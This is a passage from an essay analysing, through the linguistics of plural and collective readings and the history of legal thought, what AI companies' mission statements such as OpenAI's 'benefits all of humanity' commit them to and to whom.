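Many linguists think that the distributive sense of a sentence often contains a silent "each", which they write as *D*. Saponaro, Carioti and colleagues illustrate this in *Reaching Meaning through Language* (2025) with "the children carry a ladder". With *D*, each child carries a ladder, and without it, they all carry the same one.

The collective formula is shorter but leaves more open, because it doesn't specify what makes humanity better off. That might be greater total wealth, a better life for the typical person or the survival of the species.

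### From "each person" to "humanity as a whole"

"AI benefits each person" has only the distributive sense, and "AI benefits humanity as a whole" has only the collective one. "All people", "all of humanity" and plain "humanity" are harder to classify.

"Humanity" resembles group nouns such as "committee" in that a committee can be a century old although no member is over 60, and humanity is about 300,000 years old. Champollion's test for group nouns is whether they can take "of" with a plural, as in "a committee of women", but not with a singular. "Humanity" fails this test, since people don't say "a humanity of people", and it is perhaps closer to the name of a species.

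Names of species can be used to talk about their members. In *Distributive kind predication*, Guerrini (2026) discusses plurals such as "dodos" and "lions". "Dodos are extinct" is about the kind, because a single dodo can't be extinct, but "Lions hunt" can mean nearly the same as "the lions of the entire world hunt". Guerrini's account covers plurals, so it doesn't apply directly to "humanity", but that word seems equally flexible, since "Humanity spends a third of its life asleep" is about individual people.

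Plurals without "all" also tolerate exceptions. In Manuel Križ and Benjamin Spector's *Interpreting plural predication*, for example, Mary can count in some contexts as having read the books on a reading list even if she skipped a few. "Mary read all the books" removes that leeway. Similarly, "AI benefits people" can be true even if a few people lose, but "AI benefits all people" can't.

Adding "all" doesn't always make a sentence distributive. Križ (2019), in *Homogeneity effects in natural language semantics*, considers "All the boys are performing *Hamlet*". The boys are putting on one production together, and none of them is performing the play by himself, but the sentence is false if some of the boys have no part in it. (Some English speakers find "all" odd in sentences like this.) AI could benefit all of humanity in a similar way by stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth, which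 would be a single benefit that everyone shared.

With a singular noun, "all of" usually means every part. If all of a flag is green, no part of it is red. The obvious parts of humanity are individual people, but one can also divide it into countries, or into rich and poor. Champollion reports that linguists disagree about whether the silent "each" applies only to individuals or can also apply to smaller groups within a larger one. So a company might say that it meant every region of the world, and that it succeeded even though some people in each region lost out. The words can mean this, but most people would probably think of individuals first.

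### What "did not benefit humanity" means

Suppose a publisher, Mr Benfleet, has published half of a set of books. "Mr Benfleet published the books" isn't true. But "Mr Benfleet didn't publish the books" isn't quite true either, because it suggests that he published none of them. Linguists call this effect homogeneity. Križ, who gives this example, notes that the natural reply to the first sentence is "Well, half of them". Adding "all" removes the effect, so "Mr Benfleet didn't publish all the books" is simply true.

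Križ and Emmanuel Chemla asked people to judge such sentences "completely true", "completely false" or "neither". For sentences in the gap, most answers were split between "completely false" and "neither", and few were "completely true". Linguists have several explanations for homogeneity, and *Homogeneity in (non)monotonic contexts* compares three of them experimentally. The results favour the view that sentences in the gap are neither true nor false.

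Because of homogeneity, a critic who says "AI did not benefit humanity" suggests that it benefited nobody, or almost nobody. If AI had cured malaria, the critic would sound wrong even if millions of people had lost their livelihoods. "AI did not benefit all of humanity" is much easier to defend, because one person who gained nothing is enough to make it true. OpenAI included "all" in its mission, which makes the mission more ambitious and failure easier to prove.

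A promise not to harm humanity would also be demanding. Champollion discusses an example in which a mob boss tells an underling to make sure "those guys don't win a car this week". The underling has to stop them from winning a car together and from winning cars separately. A company that promised not to harm humanity would likewise have to avoid harming people individually and harming the species as a whole. If it promised to benefit humanity instead, it could argue that either kind of benefit was enough.

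"Humanity as a whole" may not show homogeneity. Križ finds that collective predicates that measure a group, such as "heavy" and "numerous", don't show it, and weighing humanity's gains against its losses is also a kind of measurement. If the phrase doesn't show homogeneity, "AI did not benefit humanity as a whole" means only that the gains didn't outweigh the losses, which could be true even if most people gained.

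### How people choose between the two senses

In 1999 Lyn Frazier, Jeremy Pacht and Keith Rayner tracked people's eyes as they read sentences such as "Sam and Maria carried one suitcase each at the airport". According to *The representation and processing of distributivity and collectivity* (Dotlačil and Brasoveanu, 2021), people read more slowly and looked back more often when "each" followed "suitcase" than when "together" did. The difference disappeared when these words came before the verb, so "each" wasn't harder in itself. Readers had apparently pictured one shared suitcase and had to revise that when they reached "each".

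Dotlačil and Brasoveanu found a similar effect with "individually" in data from 85 students who read sentences such as "The girls wrote a sonnet individually" one word at a time. In a second experiment, with 51 students, "individually" slowed readers down after "won an award" but tended to speed them up after "won" alone. They prefer the explanation that "won an award" needs the silent "each" if every girl is to have her own award, and that readers avoid this extra structure when they can. "Benefits humanity" may be more like "won", because it contains nothing like "an award" that has to be multiplied. If so, readers might have no preference for the collective sense, although the experiments varied how people understood the subject of a sentence, not its object.

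Children and adults also interpret such sentences differently. Syrett and Musolino (2013), in *Collectivity, distributivity, and the interpretation of numerical expressions*, showed them short videos, such as two boys pushing toy cars. Both age groups accepted "Two boys pushed a car" whether the boys shared a car or had one each. When the sentence ended in "together", children still accepted it for separate cars about 83% of the time, compared with 24% for adults. Asked which picture best matched the sentence without "together", adults strongly preferred the shared car, while children slightly preferred the separate ones.

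The children weren't just agreeing with everything. In *All together now* (2016), Syrett and Musolino changed the videos so that the boys took turns, and acceptance of "together" fell to 60%. It fell to 20% among children who also talked to a puppet and heard other sentences that drew attention to the timing.

The adults may have this preference because they expect a speaker who means "each" to say so. De Koster, Hendriks and Spenader tested this in *Child-Like Adults* (2021) by giving Dutch adults a second task that occupied their working memory, which should make such reasoning harder. The adults' answers became more like children's. If this explanation is right, OpenAI's choice not to write "each person" is some evidence that it didn't mean each person. But it did write "all", which readers could take as a sign that it meant to leave nobody out.

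Other experiments suggest that people don't share one default. Maldonado, Chemla and Spector (2017), in *Priming plural ambiguities*, studied sentences like "Two boys have three balloons", in which the boys may have three balloons each or three between them. They tested whether seeing one sense would make people more likely to choose it next time, an effect called priming. People matched sentences about connected shapes to pictures. They chose the "three each" picture 68% of the time after examples that forced that sense, 58% after examples that forced the other, and 61% after neither.

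Jiang, Ren and colleagues, in *Plural priming revisited*, repeated the experiment but also recorded people's choices before any priming. Of 71 people, 45 leaned towards "three each", 22 towards "three between them" and four towards neither. The 45 chose "three each" 93% of the time at first, but only about 81% of the time later in the experiment, even when no priming examples came immediately before. So people start with different preferences, and a few minutes of examples can shift them.

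These experiments are only weak evidence about a corporate charter. The participants judged sentences about suitcases, toy cars and shapes, not benefits to humanity, and the groups were tiny. Saponaro and colleagues mention a study in which children chose collective pictures more often when more characters took part. That might suggest a group of eight billion encourages the collective sense, but the study involved only a handful of cartoon characters. The experiments also measure how people interpret a sentence within seconds, whereas a company's founders and lawyers may argue over a phrase for weeks. At best, this research could help predict how the public would understand a mission. It can't show what the founders meant or how a court would interpret their words.

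### One million people worse off

Suppose AI makes one million people €10,000 worse off each and everyone else €1,000 better off. In a world of 8.3 billion people, about one person in 8,300 loses.

| Sentence | Is it true? |
|---|---|
| AI benefits each person. | No. |
| AI benefits all people. | No, because "all" rules out exceptions. |
| AI benefits all of humanity. | No, if this means every person. Yes, if it means every country and each country gains overall. |
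| AI benefits humanity. | In the distributive sense, it is strictly neither true nor false, but close enough to true for many purposes. In the collective sense, yes, if humanity gains overall. |
| AI benefits humanity as a whole. | Yes, if the gains outweigh the losses. |

A company might hope to make "benefits all of humanity" true by reading "all of humanity" collectively. The *Hamlet* example suggests that this won't work, because "all" would still require everyone to have a part in the benefit, and the million have none. The company would have to say that it used "all of humanity" loosely, to mean "humanity as a whole". People do sometimes talk like that, but "all" then adds very little to the meaning.

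Measured in money, humanity as a whole clearly gains, because the winners gain about €8.3 trillion and the losers lose €10 billion. Each loser would have to lose about €8.3 million before the total gain disappeared. But total wealth is a poor measure of whether humanity has benefited. If one man gained €10 trillion and everyone else lost €1,000, the total would rise by about €1.7 trillion, and hardly anyone would call that a benefit to humanity. If the million losers had died instead of losing €10,000 each, many people would deny that any number of €1,000 gains could make up for their deaths. That disagreement is about ethics, so a better theory of plurals won't settle it.

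It also matters who the million are. If they are scattered around the world, an economist discussing average incomes could say "AI benefits humanity" without misleading anyone. If they are the entire population of a small country, the same sentence would mislead people at a meeting about which countries need help. "AI benefits all of humanity" would then be false even if it meant only that every country gains.

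### Who must benefit and who is owed

If Rosa is one of the million and "all of humanity" means every person, she can truthfully say that AI has not benefited all of humanity. But OpenAI may not have broken a promise to her, because she may be only a beneficiary, like Tom's father. The phrase "benefits all of humanity" identifies who is supposed to gain, but not whom the company was addressing.

The wording may still be indirect evidence that the promise is owed to each person. A company that undertakes to benefit every person has considered people one by one, so it is somewhat more likely to have meant to be answerable to each of them. But it could have made that promise to humanity as one body, or adopted it as an aim owed to nobody. So the word "all" is fairly good evidence that the mission fails if Rosa loses, but only weak evidence that OpenAI promised her anything.

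## What the companies' documents say

OpenAI's mission did not always contain the word "all", and for some years the company worded it differently in different places. Other AI companies use different wording. In each text, it matters who is supposed to benefit, whom, if anyone, the company has obligations to, whether the company makes a commitment or only states a belief, and whether it has kept the power to change the text later.

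### OpenAI's mission before 2025

When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, it said its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", unconstrained by a need to make money. It also wanted individuals to have the technology, saying in the same announcement that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and as broadly and evenly distributed as possible. OpenAI did not say that it owed anyone either the benefit or the technology.

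American nonprofits must briefly describe their mission in their annual tax returns. These descriptions have some legal weight, because the tax authority can use them to judge whether a nonprofit is keeping to its mission and still deserves its tax exemption. Willison (2026) compared OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*.

| Filing for | What OpenAI wrote or changed |
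|---|---|
| 2016 | Its goal is to benefit "humanity as a whole", and it wants AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". |
| 2018 | It drops a passage about openly sharing its plans and capabilities. |
| 2020 | It drops "as a whole", leaving "humanity". |
| 2021 | Its mission is now to build AI that "benefits humanity", not AI "most likely to" do so. |
| 2022 | It adds "safely" before "benefits humanity". |
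| 2024 | It deletes almost everything and writes that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". |

OpenAI's 2024 version is stricter than the first because it adds "all of", but laxer because it omits the only words about how large each person's share should be. If AI made one man a trillion euros richer and everybody else one euro richer, it would benefit all of humanity, but very unevenly.

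Willison also points out that the new version doesn't mention safety. The omission may mean less than it seems to, since the form asks only for a brief description. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of the technology.

The change from "humanity as a whole" to "all of humanity" is harder to interpret. OpenAI used the second phrase in its 2018 Charter but kept using the first in its tax returns for 2018 and 2019. When it restructured in 2025, it wrote that it was still dedicated to "that same mission" for which it had been founded. If the mission never changed, OpenAI must regard the two phrases as equivalent, and it would be a mistake to infer much from the word "all". The alternative is that the phrases differ in meaning and OpenAI did change its mission.

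### The Charter

The Charter is the closest thing to a promise that OpenAI has published. In it, OpenAI uses "commit" or "committed" five times and "believe" once. OpenAI commits to using any influence it gains over AGI's deployment "for the benefit of all" and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power".

But OpenAI also left itself some flexibility. It introduces the Charter as reflecting its "strategy", and people expect strategies to change. It will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve the same outcome. This is like Maya promising Tom that she will either drive his father to the hospital or help somebody else do it.

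OpenAI also made a much more specific commitment. It was worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The rival's position is more like that of Tom's father than Tom's. The rival would gain a great deal from OpenAI's help, but it would be odd if it could release OpenAI from the commitment, because OpenAI made it for the sake of everyone a race would endanger.

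The Charter contains no rule for changing it. OpenAI did warn that it expected to publish less of its research as safety and security concerns grew. It gave no such warning about its other commitments, so a lawyer might infer that it meant those to last. That inference would be fair if the Charter were a contract, but it is weaker for a web page that nobody negotiated.

### The 2025 restructuring

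The Charter gained some legal backing when OpenAI restructured. In its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that its for-profit company would publish the Charter as a description of the principles it "will use to execute the Mission". Delaware's attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that the company use those principles. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), a lawyer in the Delaware office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". The group adds that the pledge to assist a rival isn't legally binding because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation.

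OpenAI's restructuring left its mission sentence unchanged but altered some more concrete commitments. OpenAI had said that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Under the new structure, the nonprofit's only rights to govern AGI are its say over safety and security and its power over the company's board. OpenAI had also capped investors' profits, with everything above the cap going to the nonprofit. The nonprofit now has ordinary shares instead, and a warrant that will give it more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. A promise to benefit humanity is easier for a company to leave unchanged than a promise about who gets the money, because anyone can check whether the company has kept the second.

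OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, described the restructuring in terms of both humanity as a whole and each person. In an announcement quoted in Built In's *OpenAI’s For-Profit Era Begins. Can It Stay True to Its Mission?*, he wrote that powerful technology must reflect "the world's collective interests", and in the next sentence that the new structure would ensure "progress serves everyone".

### The 2026 principles, and whether they replaced the Charter

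On 26 April, Altman (2026) repeated the mission in *Our principles* and listed five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Under prosperity he wrote, "We want a future where everyone can have an excellent life." Under empowerment he wrote that AI can help everyone achieve their goals and that "society as a whole will benefit".

"Everyone can have" is weaker than "everyone will have". If Rosa loses her job to AI and has a free chatbot on her phone, OpenAI might say that she *can* have an excellent life but hasn't achieved one yet. On a fair reading, the phrase must mean a real chance and not just access to a product. Even so, it is a promise of opportunity, whereas "benefits all of humanity" is a promise of a result. Elsewhere Altman expects only that "most people" could live more meaningful lives than most can today.

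Altman also wants key decisions about AI to be made through "democratic processes" and not only by AI companies. Releasing OpenAI from its mission looks like such a decision, so OpenAI could hardly object to asking the public. But Altman doesn't say who would vote or how. And if people do hold claims against OpenAI, the company can't give a majority the power to waive them just by publishing a principle.

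In the Charter, commitments outnumber beliefs by five to one. Altman uses "believe" seven times and "committed" once, in a closing line about making the future better than the past. He also says that OpenAI "will" do several things, including being open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". He gives the example of periods when it might have to give up some empowerment for more resilience. OpenAI thus reserves the power to amend its principles, and because Altman said so at the outset, that power clearly covers the 2026 principles.

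Some journalists thought these principles replaced the Charter. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reports that Altman was rewriting the company's principles, and Euronews (2026) also presented the document as a change. Their reading is understandable, because Altman doesn't mention the Charter, and neither does OpenAI in its policy agenda of June 2026, where it says that "five core principles" guide its work.

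Altman did not redefine the mission, since he repeats the old sentence word for word. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, and the company could not just take it down, because it has agreed with California to publish it and can't end that agreement alone. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stood by the pledge to assist a rival, and to explain how it was preparing to carry it out. If Altman had meant to repeal the Charter, he would have broken his own principle about openness in the same document that announced that principle.

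The Charter still stands, but OpenAI now seems to follow its 2026 principles instead. Under the Charter, OpenAI would have to stop competing with a careful rival that was about to build AGI. In the 2026 principles, Altman only expects "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other AGI projects before going further. OpenAI might argue that its principle of adaptability lets it relax the older commitment. But just as someone can't add a condition on Friday to a promise made on Monday, OpenAI can't use a power it reserved in 2026 to amend what it undertook in 2018.

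OpenAI used the language of commitment again on 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and Greg Brockman wrote there that we must preserve "individual agency, freedom, and humanity's control over its own future". Agency belongs to individuals, but control over humanity's future can't be divided among them, and the pronoun is "its", which Peter Jones associates with a group that has a standing of its own. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". It isn't quite clear whether OpenAI was making the commitment or announcing that it was willing to.

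### Anthropic

Anthropic has never been a nonprofit, and its mission is in its certificate of incorporation. Willison (2026) reports that the 2021 certificate committed the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions, up to 2024, replaced that phrase with "for the long term benefit of humanity".

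Both versions fit a promise to humanity as one body better than a promise to each person. A culture can improve without every member improving, and a long-term benefit may go mostly to people who aren't yet born. Both also concern Anthropic's conduct more than the outcome. If Anthropic developed its models responsibly and another company's system caused a disaster, Anthropic could say it had done what its certificate required. OpenAI could not say this so easily, because its mission is to *ensure* that AGI benefits everyone.

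Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October to sell shares to the public, says it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its public benefit purpose. This duty to balance doesn't put humanity first, whereas OpenAI's Charter calls the duty to humanity "primary". The second of the three interests does cover individuals, such as a translator who loses work to Claude, whatever happens to humanity as a whole.

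Anthropic would probably not owe the translator anything in law, however. Under Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the stated public benefit. This applies to OpenAI's for-profit company too. A company can promise more than the law requires, so the statute doesn't settle the moral question, but this legal form is a strange choice for a company that wants to be answerable to each human being.

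The legal form of a public benefit corporation does more to widen directors' discretion than to give anyone else a claim. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Twitter as an example. Even if its directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, Musk's offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations. Experts told the same reporter that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when public benefit "becomes costly".

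Anthropic has already changed its certificate at least once, and humanity has no vote on further changes. Delaware companies amend their certificates through their boards and stockholders. After the share sale, Anthropic's seven founders will together have 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, so they could probably pass an amendment proposed by the board, unless the certificate sets a higher voting threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust will generally choose most of the board, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found the certificate mostly standard, but it was written without access to the agreement that governs the Trust, which was not public at the time.

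Anthropic uses more distributive language in its public writing than in its legal filings in Delaware. Its *Public Benefit Report* page lists five pillars. Under the fourth, prosperity "empowers every person to pursue a good life", and the fifth is that AI's benefits "are shared by everyone". Both describe a future that Anthropic hopes for, and in the report itself the company says it can reach some of its aims only with the help of others.

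The foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) also contains a rare use of the verb "owe". Daniela Amodei, the company's president, writes that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work". This is an obligation to report truthfully to the public, not to provide the benefit itself. Anthropic could meet it by honestly reporting that it had failed humanity.

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published in October, is more concrete. It commits 5% of the company's shares to a new fund if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic is formally committing the shares to itself, and Hobbes argued that someone bound only to himself can release himself. Anthropic chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between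 kinds of giving, such as donations to nonprofits or payments to "specific populations".

### Google, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has described its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Like Anthropic's purpose, this mission covers how the laboratory works and what the work is for. It doesn't contain the word "all", a commitment to anyone, or a rule for changing the mission.

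Google's earlier statements show how little such texts may bind a company. According to ABC News, Google included the motto "Don't Be Evil" in its prospectus when it went public in 2004. The motto had no legal force, and critics say that Google abandoned it. In 2018 Google published AI principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance, and in February 2025 it removed the list. It had said in 2018 that it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned, which is a kind of reserved power, but people who were told that Google would not build weapons might not expect "adapt" to include building them.

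Microsoft's mission since 2015 has been to empower "every person and every organization on the planet" to achieve more. No other mission here is so plainly about each person, yet hardly anyone would think Microsoft had wronged someone who has never used a computer.

When Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023, the company's stated aim was to understand the true nature of the universe. This aim includes no promise to humanity. If xAI abandoned the aim, its investors might object, but the rest of us would have no complaint under its mission. xAI could also achieve the aim without making anybody better off.

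### The texts side by side

| Text | Who should benefit | Who is owed something | How firmly | How it may change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announcement, 2015 | "Humanity as a whole" | Nobody named | A goal | Silent |
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | "All of humanity" | Humanity, through a "fiduciary duty" | "We commit" | Silent, except on publishing research |
| OpenAI tax filings for 2020 to 2023 | "Humanity" | Nobody named | A mission or goal | Silent |
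| OpenAI tax filing for 2024 | "All of humanity" | Nobody named | A mission | Silent |
| OpenAI's agreement with California, 2025 | "All of humanity" | The nonprofit, its mission and its "public beneficiaries" | "Will" and "shall" | Both parties must agree to end it. The company needs the nonprofit's approval to change its mission. |
| OpenAI principles, April 2026 | "Everyone", and "society as a whole" | Nobody named | Mostly "we believe" and "we want" | OpenAI may change them and will explain why |
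| Anthropic certificate, 2021 | Humanity, through its "improvement" | Nobody named | "Will promote" | By amendment |
| Anthropic certificate, later versions to 2024 | Humanity, in the "long term" | Nobody named | "Will promote" | By amendment |
| Anthropic securities filing, October 2026 | Humanity, stockholders and people materially affected | Nobody owed the benefit itself | A legal requirement to balance | By amendment |
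| Anthropic public benefit report, 2026 | "Every person" and "everyone" | The public, but only an honest account | A hoped-for outcome | A new report each year |
| Google DeepMind mission | Humanity | Nobody named | A mission | Silent |
| Microsoft mission, 2015 | "Every person and every organization" | Nobody named | A mission | Silent |
| xAI goal, 2023 | Nobody | Nobody named | A goal | Silent |

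### One promisee or many

The companies' more recent language suggests a benefit that reaches individuals. OpenAI's statement that "everyone can have an excellent life" would be false if humanity flourished but the inhabitants of one island had no chance of such a life. OpenAI would find it hard to defend itself by pointing to world output. But Microsoft also talks about every person, so this wording is evidence about who should gain, not about who holds a claim.

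The strongest evidence for a single promisee is the Charter's sentence about a fiduciary duty "to humanity". It is the only text in the table in which a company names humanity as the party to whom it owes a duty. OpenAI follows it with a promise to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. By calling the duty "primary", OpenAI ranks humanity above others with claims on the company, such as investors, as though humanity were also a single party.

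However, a fiduciary can owe the same duty to many people. Suppose a grandmother leaves money in trust for three grandchildren. The trustee might say "my duty is to the family", but owes proper care to each grandchild. If one of them agrees to a reckless investment and it fails, only the other two can complain. This is how release works on the distributive reading. "To humanity" could likewise be shorthand for "to each person".

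OpenAI's agreement with California supports this reading, because it gives the nonprofit's board duties to "public beneficiaries", in the plural. But the same sentence gives the board a duty to "the Mission". A mission can't complain, forgive or release anyone from a promise, so lawyers evidently use "duty to" even for things that can't be promisees. The phrase in the Charter may therefore be weaker evidence for the collective reading than it first appears, and it isn't strong evidence for the distributive one either.

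The word "fiduciary" makes OpenAI's duty harder to escape. You can release a friend from a promise to give you a lift without being told anything first, but a trustee who asks beneficiaries to forgive a breach must normally tell them everything relevant beforehand. If OpenAI meant the word seriously, it would have to be as open with anyone it asked to release it from its duty.

### Reading ambiguity against the company

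If a term in a contract has two reasonable meanings, courts generally prefer the one that is worse for the party who wrote it, because that party could have been clearer and shouldn't gain from the ambiguity. Lawyers call this rule *contra proferentem*, "against the one who puts it forward", and courts mostly use it when other evidence can't settle the meaning.

The rule sometimes favours the person who owes the debt. When Romans created debts by question and answer, their jurists read doubtful words against the creditor, who had framed the question. French law today resolves doubts in a negotiated contract in the debtor's favour, but doubts in a standard form against whoever proposed it. These rules all take account of who chose the words. OpenAI wrote its Charter alone, so any of them would probably count against OpenAI. They would have less force for the agreement with California, because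 the state's lawyers helped shape it.

The eighteenth-century philosopher William Paley gave a moral version of the idea. He described how the conqueror Temures promised a garrison that no blood would be shed if it surrendered, and then buried the soldiers alive. This fit one possible meaning of his words, but Paley argued that a promisor is bound by what he believed the promisee took the promise to mean, so Temures had broken his promise.

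Both rules help Rosa on the question of who must benefit. A person who reads "all of humanity" will normally assume it includes her, and OpenAI must have known that. So if AI leaves her worse off, the company shouldn't be able to reply that it meant humanity on average, or every continent.

A rule for choosing between two meanings of a promise helps much less in deciding whether there is a promise at all. It can't turn a slogan into a promise, and "For a better village" doesn't bind the firm just because it is vague. The Charter repeatedly uses the words "we commit", so it contains something the rule might apply to, but the 2026 principles contain very little, since they are mostly beliefs and hopes.

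The companies' documents also don't specify who holds the promise. Choosing the reading that is worse for the company doesn't settle this, because each reading is worse in a different way. If the promise is owed to each person, anyone on Earth could complain that it was broken, whereas if it is owed to humanity as one body, no representative could release the company from it. Paley's rule, that a promise binds in the sense the promiser believed the promisee understood it, doesn't help either. Few readers of the Charter can have had any view about who could release OpenAI, and OpenAI can't have believed that they did.

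Besides, what is worst for the company may also be bad for the people the rule should protect, as Victor's veto would be. When a court reads an unclear insurance policy against the insurer, it knows whom it is protecting, because the policy names the policyholder.

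## Whether a majority can release what is owed to everyone

Victor's veto would matter much less if a majority of humanity could release OpenAI from its promise. Perhaps it could, since most large groups decide things by some kind of majority, and few people think an election is illegitimate because one voter preferred the loser. But a majority can't cancel every obligation. If Victor has lent a neighbour €50, the people on their street can't cancel the debt by voting on it, even if Victor gets a vote.

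### What touches all must be approved by all

Medieval lawyers had a maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. Condorelli (2013), in *Quod omnes tangit, debet ab omnibus approbari*, traces it to a law of the emperor Justinian under which guardians who managed a child's property together could end the arrangement only if they all agreed. The maxim had spread to politics by 1295, when Edward I of England quoted it in summoning the clergy to parliament. Pope Boniface VIII put it into a collection of church law in 1298.

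Taken literally, the maxim would give every member of every group a veto. Lawyers avoided this by distinguishing what people share as a college, such as the clergy of a cathedral, from what they share as individuals. A majority could settle the college's business. For what people share as individuals, Dino del Mugello, who wrote an influential commentary on the maxim, gave the example of co-owners of a field who want to grant someone a permanent right over it, such as a right of way. The grant has no effect unless they all consent.

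Canon 119 of the Catholic Church's *Code of Canon Law* still requires the approval of all for "what touches all as individuals." On other matters, a college normally decides by an absolute majority of the members present, as long as most of those entitled to attend have come. In a college of 100, 26 members could therefore decide a question if only 51 turned up. Canon 127 draws the same line for a superior who must get consent before acting. A majority of those present is enough when the superior needs the consent of a college, but one refusal makes the act invalid when the superior needs the consent of certain people as individuals.

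This is close to the contrast between the collective and distributive readings of OpenAI's promise, and some late medieval writers used the same words. Retallick (2019), in *Nominalism and Conciliarism*, cites the theologian Pierre d'Ailly, who held that the pope had no power over all the clergy "taken collectively" but did have power over them "taken distributively", meaning over each of them. On the collective reading, humanity would act as a college, so a majority could release OpenAI. On the distributive reading, the release would touch people as individuals, so all of them would have to agree. The joint reading would also require unanimity, as it does for Dino's landowners, who share a single field without forming a body that owns it.

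But the word "touches" is rather vague. In 1912, when the Church was preparing its first modern code, one bishop asked whether the rule meant that a single dissenter could block a decision. The bishop of Dublin objected that the election of a religious superior touches every member of the house as an individual, yet nobody requires it to be unanimous. Musci (2025) reports both comments in *Quod omnes tangit, ab omnibus tractari et approbari debet*, along with the canon lawyer Orio Giacchi's 1952 answer that the rule protects members' rights but not all their interests. By that test, monks have an interest in who becomes their superior, but no right to the one they want. But a new personal duty imposed by the majority, such as an extra fast, would bind only the monks who agreed to it.

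Giacchi's distinction between a right and an interest matches the one between a promisee and a beneficiary. AI touches everybody, so on a loose reading the maxim would give each of us a veto over almost everything an AI company does. On Giacchi's reading, Victor has a veto only if OpenAI owes him the promise. So we can't use the maxim to work out who is owed the promise, but if each person is, the maxim gives each of them a veto.

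Even the pope's authority had limits of this kind. The canon lawyer Giovanni d'Andrea thought that the pope could require celibacy of future acolytes (a minor order of clergy), but not of men who had become acolytes while acolytes were still free to marry. A cathedral canon's right to his share of the income, by contrast, was subject to the needs of the Church, so a majority of his colleagues could reduce it in a genuine emergency without his consent. Whether a majority can take away a member's right thus depends partly on the terms on which he received it.

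Giacchi also held that a decision made without the necessary consent is ineffective but not invalid. On this view, if everybody except Victor voted to release OpenAI, the vote would have no effect until he agreed, but the others would not need to vote again if he did.

### Where a majority gets its authority

Canon law takes for granted that a college's majority speaks for the college, but Hobbes argues in *De Cive* that "it is not from nature" that a majority's consent counts as everyone's. It does so only when the holder of supreme power assembles the subjects, puts a question to them and decides that the majority will stand for all. Without such an arrangement, a vote shows only which side had more people. Hobbes thought that most people get this wrong, and that many treat even a few citizens as the whole city if those few agree with them.

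No one has ever made this arrangement for humanity. If five billion people voted to release OpenAI from its promise, Hobbes would therefore say that those five billion had released it and the other 3.3 billion had not.

Hobbes says in *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, that anyone who voluntarily joins an assembly has tacitly agreed to accept what its majority decides, even if they dissent. OpenAI might then argue that Victor accepted the result of a worldwide vote by voting in it. That would be reasonable if he could have kept his claim by not voting. But if OpenAI would have treated his claim as cancelled whether or not he voted, he may have voted only to protect himself, and in that case he didn't agree to give up his claim.

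Hobbes has a harsher answer for people who never joined. He says they must submit to the majority's decision or remain in a state of war with the others, who may then destroy them without injustice. This gives Victor a strong motive to go along with the majority, but it doesn't explain how the majority could have given up his claim for him.

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) gives majorities a more natural basis. Locke argues that people who have formed a community are one body, and one body can move only one way. It must go "whither the greater force carries it", which he identifies with the consent of the majority. He also argues that a society that needed unanimity would not "outlast the day it was born in", because illness and business keep people away from meetings and those who attend disagree.

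The comparison with physical force isn't very convincing, because voting counts people regardless of how hard they push. If 51 people lean gently on one side of a cart and 49 push hard on the other, the cart goes the way the 49 want.

The practical argument for majority rule is better, but it applies more to making laws than to releasing someone from a promise. A state that can't decide whether to defend itself may not survive, whereas if humanity can't agree to release OpenAI, the promise just stays in force. In an emergency, the company might be justified in breaking it without waiting for a vote.

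Locke's argument also doesn't help OpenAI because it covers only people who have already made a community "by the consent of every individual". He says that those who don't join keep the liberty they had before. Jean-Jacques Rousseau made the same assumption explicit in *The Social Contract* (1762). In the chapter *That We Must Always Go Back to a First Convention*, he asks how a hundred men who want a master can have the right to vote on behalf of ten who don't. He answers that majority voting is itself a convention and "presupposes unanimity, on one occasion at least". Rousseau was arguing against Hugo Grotius, who had said that a people can give itself to a king, but his question poses the same problem for anyone who wants Locke's majority to bind all of humanity.

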